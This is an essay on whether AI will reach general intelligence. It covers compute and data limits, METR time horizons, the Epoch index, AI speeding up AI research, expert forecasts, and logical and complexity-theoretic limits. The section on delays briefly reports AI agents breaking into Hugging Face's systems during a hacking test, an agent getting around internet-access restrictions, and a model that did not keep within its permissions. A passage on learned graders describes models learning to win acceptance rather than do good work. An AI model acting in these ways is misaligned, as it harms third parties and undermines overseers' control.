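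The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the worry in the Daily Nous discussion. A huge table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would give perfect answers, but nobody would call it intelligent, so behaviour alone can't define intelligence. He adds that knowing how something came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour, just as we would judge fruit in a shop more carefully if we knew that people were making convincing fakes.

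Maudlin is right that the table is a counterexample to the definition, but it gives less reason for doubt in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, about as many as the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. No real machine can contain such a table, so a model that answers new questions well must be computing the answers by some method that needs less storage. Varied and unfamiliar tests can help show how wide a range of questions that method can handle.

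Each side also accuses the other of changing the definition. Chen and colleagues think that critics demand more of machines than of people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that enthusiasts have lowered the standard, and cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which requires an agent to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Both complaints have some basis, because there was never a single agreed standard. Today's models have met the standard in Turing's game, which called for five minutes of convincing text. They have not met the standard of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 and wanted systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

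The choice of definition can also be worth a lot of money. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, and Scientific American reports that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that it had done so. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A panel using that definition could accept all the evidence that Chen and colleagues give and still conclude that OpenAI had not reached AGI.

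## Will progress continue across domains?

Machines will probably keep improving at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. None of the things driving this progress had clearly run out by November 2026. The evidence for continued improvement is much weaker for tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as deciding which research idea deserves a year's work or what a vague request means.

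### What drives progress, and what could run out

The oldest driver of progress is computing power. A larger network that trains on more text predicts text better, and models that predict text better have generally done better on other tests too. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that more computing power in basic training still improves models.

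But each improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute, not a fixed extra amount. If every step takes ten times as much, a company that spends $100 million on one training run must spend $1 billion on the next, $10 billion on the one after, and $1 trillion two steps later. Electricity sets a similar limit. A company that used one gigawatt and doubled its use every year would need about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity use.

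Text may run out sooner, because people write it much more slowly than companies build data centres. A company that trained on a tenth of all usable text and tripled the amount every year would run out in just over two years. It could then reuse old text, add video or have models write practice material, though the models' mistakes can spoil that material unless the company filters them out. Bengio and colleagues think a shortage of data or energy could plausibly slow or stop progress before 2030.

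Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check also sped up progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models that don't write out their reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Part of this gain may be a one-off. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount many times over without buying more chips, by moving compute from other training. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, moving compute can at most double it, and after that it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Models also learn less per hour of computing from longer tasks. If one attempt takes an hour instead of a minute, the same machines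 can make only a sixtieth as many attempts, and each attempt may still be marked only right or wrong.

Models can also use more computation on each question, mainly by writing out more steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what they can do without written steps on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 got about half the answers right on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer at this rate has doubled only about once a year since 2019. With written steps and tools, models can do software tasks that take people hours.

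This computation, unlike training, costs money every time somebody asks a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers, but few employers could justify the list price for ordinary office work.

Better algorithms get the same result from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. After two years at that rate, one chip can do training that once took 36. So progress could continue for some time even if nobody built another data centre. But nobody knows how many good ideas remain, and progress would probably slow down because researchers need compute to test them.

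Companies introduced several of these changes at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the faster trend to reasoning models but can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning.

### AI that helps to build AI

The newest driver of progress is AI's contribution to AI research. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, progress could accelerate by itself. Some people call this an intelligence explosion.

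The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

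In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company could still be moving only about twice as fast. Suppose people spend half the time between an idea and a result on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. The total time falls to 54% of what it was (0.5 + 0.5/12), so research goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if the staff's own work took no time, research would only double in speed. In this example, compute for experiments would soon become the bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but people's estimates of their own productivity are not very reliable.

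Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the report convincing but grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in 2026 and no other change in pace. The steady acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included.

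Other causes are also possible. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much less evidence that AI was the main reason.

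OpenAI's figures show that the help is uneven. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks that involved launching one, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of progress, METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5's horizon in 2025 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent usually finishes several times faster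 than a person.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are around four months.

The tests then became too easy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this already looked too low, as she admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

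On 20 November METR published a new version that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

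In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

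Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. This makes different parts of the chart hard to compare, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have moved through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly for this reason. But their horizons also grew fast after they had passed it, so the small difference in difficulty within that range can't explain the whole trend.

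### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, much as an exam board can compare pupils who took different exams if enough of them had some exams in common. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

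Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points in June 2026, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 159 to 166, so small differences between models mean little. The trend since September 2024 is more informative and is close to a straight line.

The index agrees fairly well with METR's chart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. But their agreement doesn't independently confirm that machines are improving at everything, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear answers.

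The index also has no natural unit. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that the step from 130 to 140 on the index is as large as the step from 150 to 160. A straight line on this index is an exponential curve in hours on METR's chart, so progress can be called faster or slower only relative to a particular measure.

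### From two working days to a month

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR's older tests could measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about 3.4 doublings. The table starts from spring 2026, when METR first measured a model at the 16-hour level.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Date |
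|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | Early 2027 |
| Four months | About 13.5 months | Spring or summer 2027 |
| Seven months | About 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon was 2.3 times longer or shorter than 16 hours, the date moves by about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months earlier or later at four months per doubling.

All three dates depend on the trend continuing. The calculation covers only software tasks that come with clear instructions and a program to score the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or contractor could do in two hours, because people who already know a project are much faster.

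### Half the time is not dependable

A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would be remarkable, but nobody could simply leave it to get on with the work.

The tasks a model can do dependably are far shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, Naam gives a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The odds of success are one to one at 50% and four to one at 80%, so cutting the task to a quarter of its length multiplies the odds by four. If this pattern continued, a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to one, would need tasks about 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, which is roughly ten minutes. This is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

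Repeated attempts can help if something can tell which attempt worked, but a model often fails at the same task every time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore solve at most about two-thirds of these tasks, and fewer when nobody can recognise a good answer.

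Companies' own records suggest that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for broken tools and ambiguous or impossible instructions. Projecting from benchmarks gives tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

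Part of this gap comes from how people estimate a task's length. As Naam says, an expert who knows the project may finish in a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. Adjusting for that would leave a gap of three or four times. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its benchmark scores, even the full 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each.

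Whether progress continues depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figures were 13% and 35%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Under that assumption, the length of task that the agents could complete half the time grew from about 50 minutes to more than two hours, but the length they could complete 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

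The last two figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported, so they could easily be wrong. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. Still, the calculation fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. It also shows how people can disagree about the same data, because the agents succeeded at long tasks much more often than before but could still do few tasks of any length dependably.

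### Do the gains carry over to work nobody can check?

Progress in mathematics and programming will probably carry over in part to other domains, because proving a theorem or repairing a program requires skills that are useful elsewhere, such as planning, noticing mistakes and giving up approaches that fail. METR has also found similar exponential trends in domains other than software. But the time horizons vary greatly between domains, and METR expects those for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

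Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, and progress has been fastest in areas where that is possible. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all three mainly about programming or mathematics. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which also tests programming but allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The gains may therefore not carry over fully even to unfamiliar programming tests. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for WeirdML and could easily have missed a change.

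In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In the same newsletter, he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That judgment is one critic's taste, and no program can check it as Lean checks a proof.

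METR has better evidence. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests alone. A program may pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain.

The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that models are behind on such tasks, but not whether they are catching up. METR would have to repeat the tests with later models to find out.

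### Forecasting science

Predicting which scientific advances will happen is a useful test because the answers become known, but only later. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines, in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*.

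The models were good at predicting how an advance would come about. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time. No model exceeded 53%, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of nine and a half months.

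When the models had to propose a method themselves, newer ones gave much more detailed answers. On a scale of 0 to 10, specificity rose from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, but the score for matching the method scientists used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. This difference is consistent with training having mainly made the answers more thorough. The matching score may also understate the models' ability, since a different method could work just as well.

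The yes-or-no questions are a doubtful test of foresight. One asked whether a method would show that certain drugs strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning was sensible, but the answer was wrong. The question existed only because somebody had published the result. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on results from before its training data ended. If it did no better on those than on later results, the questions may mostly test knowledge of obscure details.

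Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their results don't show whether experts would beat current models. We also don't know whether training would remove the weakness. A company could train a model on old scientific papers, hide what happened next and reward correct forecasts, which would turn a question of judgement into one a program can check.

### Graders that learn

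Developers can also train a model on open-ended work by having a second model grade it. They might give the grader a list of criteria written by experts, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main risks, or train it on examples that people have rated. The first model then learns to produce answers that score well.

A model trained with a learned grader may learn to get its work accepted by the grader instead of doing good work. Suppose a model writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 10 are good, and the grader accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It will accept 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so most of the reward goes to proposals that only look good. If 500 of the 1,000 were good, the same grader would accept 450 good proposals and only 25 bad ones. Learned graders should therefore work much better for improving a skill the model already has than for teaching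 it a new one.

This makes METR's test with philosophical arguments important, because a model that judges arguments less well than people do will also be poor at training other models to argue. Better graders could remove this obstacle, but training them requires people whose judgement is good enough to copy.

Progress seems more likely on requests with missing details. In the experiments with clarifying questions, simulated users let researchers check the results, and fairly modest training improved the models' questions. Many tasks that look impossible to check may have a checkable version like this. A checkable version of choosing a ten-year research programme is harder to imagine, because the result takes years to appear and nobody sees what the rejected programmes would have achieved.

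The most direct test of whether gains in mathematics and code carry over to other domains would be to train two copies of a model, one of them with extra mathematics and code. Experts could then judge the copies' open-ended work on unrelated tasks without knowing which copy wrote it. If they clearly prefer the work of the copy with the extra training, the gains are general. Comparing last year's model with this year's can't show this, because companies change many other things between versions.

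### Delays by choice, and slow adoption

Some delays in 2026 came from security incidents rather than limits on what machines could learn. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

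OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2, came out in November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

Longer pauses are possible. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagree.

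If such a slowdown happens, scores will rise more slowly, but this will not be evidence of a technical limit. Deliberately delaying a release can also hide progress. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training at least three models that it had not released when METR published its report, so a chart of public models would have missed them.

Slow adoption is a separate issue from what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people do. A hospital may also wait years to use a system that already works, because it has to buy equipment, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

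### The case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". There is good reason to expect this, because companies can move existing compute into reinforcement learning only once and can't keep multiplying their spending by ten. Epoch's index showed no sign of slowing by June 2026, but that is little evidence against a forecast about 2027. A better test will be whether the best score rises by much less than 14 points that year, provided that companies haven't paused their work.

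Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, which text describes only in part. Even if he is right, the limit applies only to language models. LeCun is working on alternatives, so he evidently thinks machines could reach human-level intelligence another way.

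Gary Marcus also criticises the method more than the goal. He expects problems wherever a program can't check the answer, and METR's results on judgement support him so far. But his objection has narrowed as models have improved. Critics who once doubted these systems could reason reliably in mathematics now mostly point to other kinds of work.

### Forecasts that are still open

The best-known forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. The magazine adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

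*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how a panel of experts and a group of people with strong forecasting records answered questions about AGI. The table compares their answers with forecasts on Metaculus, which is open to anyone, and with the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023.

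| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI speeds up its own development in an intelligence explosion | 2027 (his expectation) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a text-only Turing test, a Winograd schema test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
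| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (forecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 |

The earlier Metaculus question is by far the easiest to satisfy. Language models came close to human accuracy on Winograd schemas in 2019 and have since passed a Turing test. The institute's standard is far higher, since a single office job in which the best people still beat AI would delay the date. Its median dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI had arrived.

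The later dates probably deserve some scepticism. The 2023 survey came before reasoning models, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But benchmarks mostly measure work that a program can check, while the institute's definition of AGI includes every kind of office work. If progress on judgement lags far behind progress on code, the experts could underestimate benchmark progress and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

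## Do logic, computation or physics put any task out of reach?

Logic puts some tasks permanently out of reach of every computer, and physics makes some predictions about the future impossible for anyone. But nobody has shown that people can do any of these tasks. Other formal arguments conclude that machines can never match ordinary human abilities, or could do so only with impossibly large resources, but these arguments depend on unproven premises.

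### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, but one that counts upwards until it reaches a negative number never stops, if it has unlimited memory. The halting problem is to write a single program that can examine any program and its input and always answer correctly whether it will stop. Turing's work of 1936 shows that this is impossible. The proof is short:

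1. Suppose that somebody has written such a program, called H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, then D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, then D stops.
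4. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

The proof holds regardless of the computer's speed or memory, and it covers neural networks because they run as programs on digital computers. This task is therefore out of reach in principle, and step 4 of the original argument, that no task is permanently out of reach, is false if taken literally.

But the theorem only rules out a single program that handles every case. It doesn't identify a particular program whose behaviour no machine could ever work out. It also allows checkers that sometimes answer "I don't know", and programmers use these to prove that some important software will finish running.

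Nothing suggests that people can solve the halting problem either. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. For example, 28 passes because it is 5 + 23. Goldbach's conjecture, which goes back to a letter Christian Goldbach wrote in 1742, implies that this program never stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops would have settled the conjecture at once, but mathematicians worked on it for over 250 years without success.

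People seem to handle such questions much as software does, with methods that work for some cases and not for others. In 2024 an online group finished sorting all the simple abstract computers with five internal states and two symbols into those that stop and those that don't. They proved that the slowest one to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. The group needed a collection of specialised programs to do this. They also found some six-state computers for which whether they stop depends on unsolved problems in number theory.

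### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The best-known attempt to show that people can do something no computer can starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a program can check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

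Gödel constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means that G is true.

Similarly, the halting problem implies that for any system that proves only true statements, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever. If the system could prove this for every such program, we could decide whether any program stops by running it while a second program lists all the system's proofs. Eventually, either the first program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. But no program can decide this for every case.

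In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove everything that a human mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so everything it can prove belongs to some formal system.
3. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own statement G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the first step.

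The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical insight is not computation, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that are not yet understood and that no computer can simulate.

Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, so the mathematician must know that the system is consistent before she can conclude that G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. He added that the machine can also prove that G is true if the machine is consistent. It can't prove G, but neither can a person unless she can prove that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely if the machine is very complicated.

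Lucas's argument requires people to know that a system containing all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident, with good reason, that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the G of that system. But experts have been wrong about systems much smaller than the one Lucas needs. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on laws that he thought were plainly true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. The laws allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

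Turing had already given a different reply in 1950, pointing out that people often answer questions wrongly too, so they shouldn't make too much of a machine's failure. Someone who finds a question one machine can't answer also hasn't beaten every machine, because another may be able to answer it. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes contradicts itself, as both language models and mathematicians do.

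Penrose's 1994 book contains a new version meant to avoid the problem with step 4. Suppose I learn that my mathematical reasoning is the same as some formal system F. I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that F proves only truths, and that it would still do so if I added the fact that I am F as an axiom. The enlarged system has its own statement G, which I now know to be true. But I worked this out using only the enlarged system, which can't prove G. This is a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that I am not F.

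But the contradiction shows only that at least one assumption is false. I may be a machine but not know which one, or I may be wrong to assume that my reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. In a review of the book, Putnam wrote that a program with all our mathematical ability might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Language models make this easier to imagine, because a company has a record of every number in its model, but nobody can tell from those numbers which mathematical claims the model will get wrong.

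People have blind spots of the same kind as G. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserted it, he would contradict himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but we don't conclude that their brains have a power that Lucas's lacks.

Even if Penrose were right, his argument would apply only to digital computers. If a physical process in the brain does something no computer can, engineers who understood the process might build a machine that uses it.

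### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A task can be possible for a computer in principle but take far too long. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, *n*. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far too many to carry out in practice.

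The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check but may take many guesses to find. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. If P and NP are different, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

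The claim that learning to behave like a person is such a problem comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

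Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in that situation. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 5% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

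The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each consist of *n* zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which is the case. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, and van Rooij's team argues from his result:

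1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run her method on them.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
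5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", whose resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing. They extend this to single abilities such as language and analogy. A later article that relies on their proof, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. But Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they claim that human-like AI is out of reach in practice, not in principle.

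Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any examples a fast program can generate, including strings and labels that have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those. The argument therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

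To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical for very simple situations. But a photograph is a large input, taking up about 1.2 million bits at a common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

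Learning works on photographs because they have structure that a method can use. For example, neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, and some networks have this assumption built into their design. Human behaviour is also highly structured, since chess players obey the rules and speakers mostly obey grammar. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to reverse it, and its output has no comparable structure for a learner to use.

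A defender of the proof could answer that people can work through a scrambling procedure by hand, so human behaviour includes hard cases too. Guerzhoy replies that they would normally need pen and paper, and that examples showing the intermediate steps might be much easier to learn from. If the training data also contained the procedure's code, the machine wouldn't have to infer the procedure from its results. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

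Test results also count against the stronger conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, but the strongest models in the proverb test matched stories far better than chance. Those stories were short, and the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But models have been completing longer tasks, with no sign that their performance falls to chance.

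### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is about its worst cases. In a standard example, called SAT, the task is to find out whether a list of conditions can be satisfied by setting each of many variables to "true" or "false". No known method is fast on every list, but there is a fast method when each condition involves only two variables, so a particular SAT problem may not be hard.

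*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a neural network with only three computing units. Deciding whether any setting of the network's numbers would classify a given set of examples correctly is already as hard as any problem in NP. Engineers still routinely train networks with billions of numbers, because they don't need to get every example right, their examples aren't designed to be difficult, and they can use a larger network than the task requires. But the result does show that training may fail to find a good network even if one exists.

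Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about two years. With 30 cities it would need over 100 trillion years. But by 2006 researchers had found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using software that could rule out huge groups of routes without checking each one. A delivery company would also be content with a route 1% longer than the shortest.

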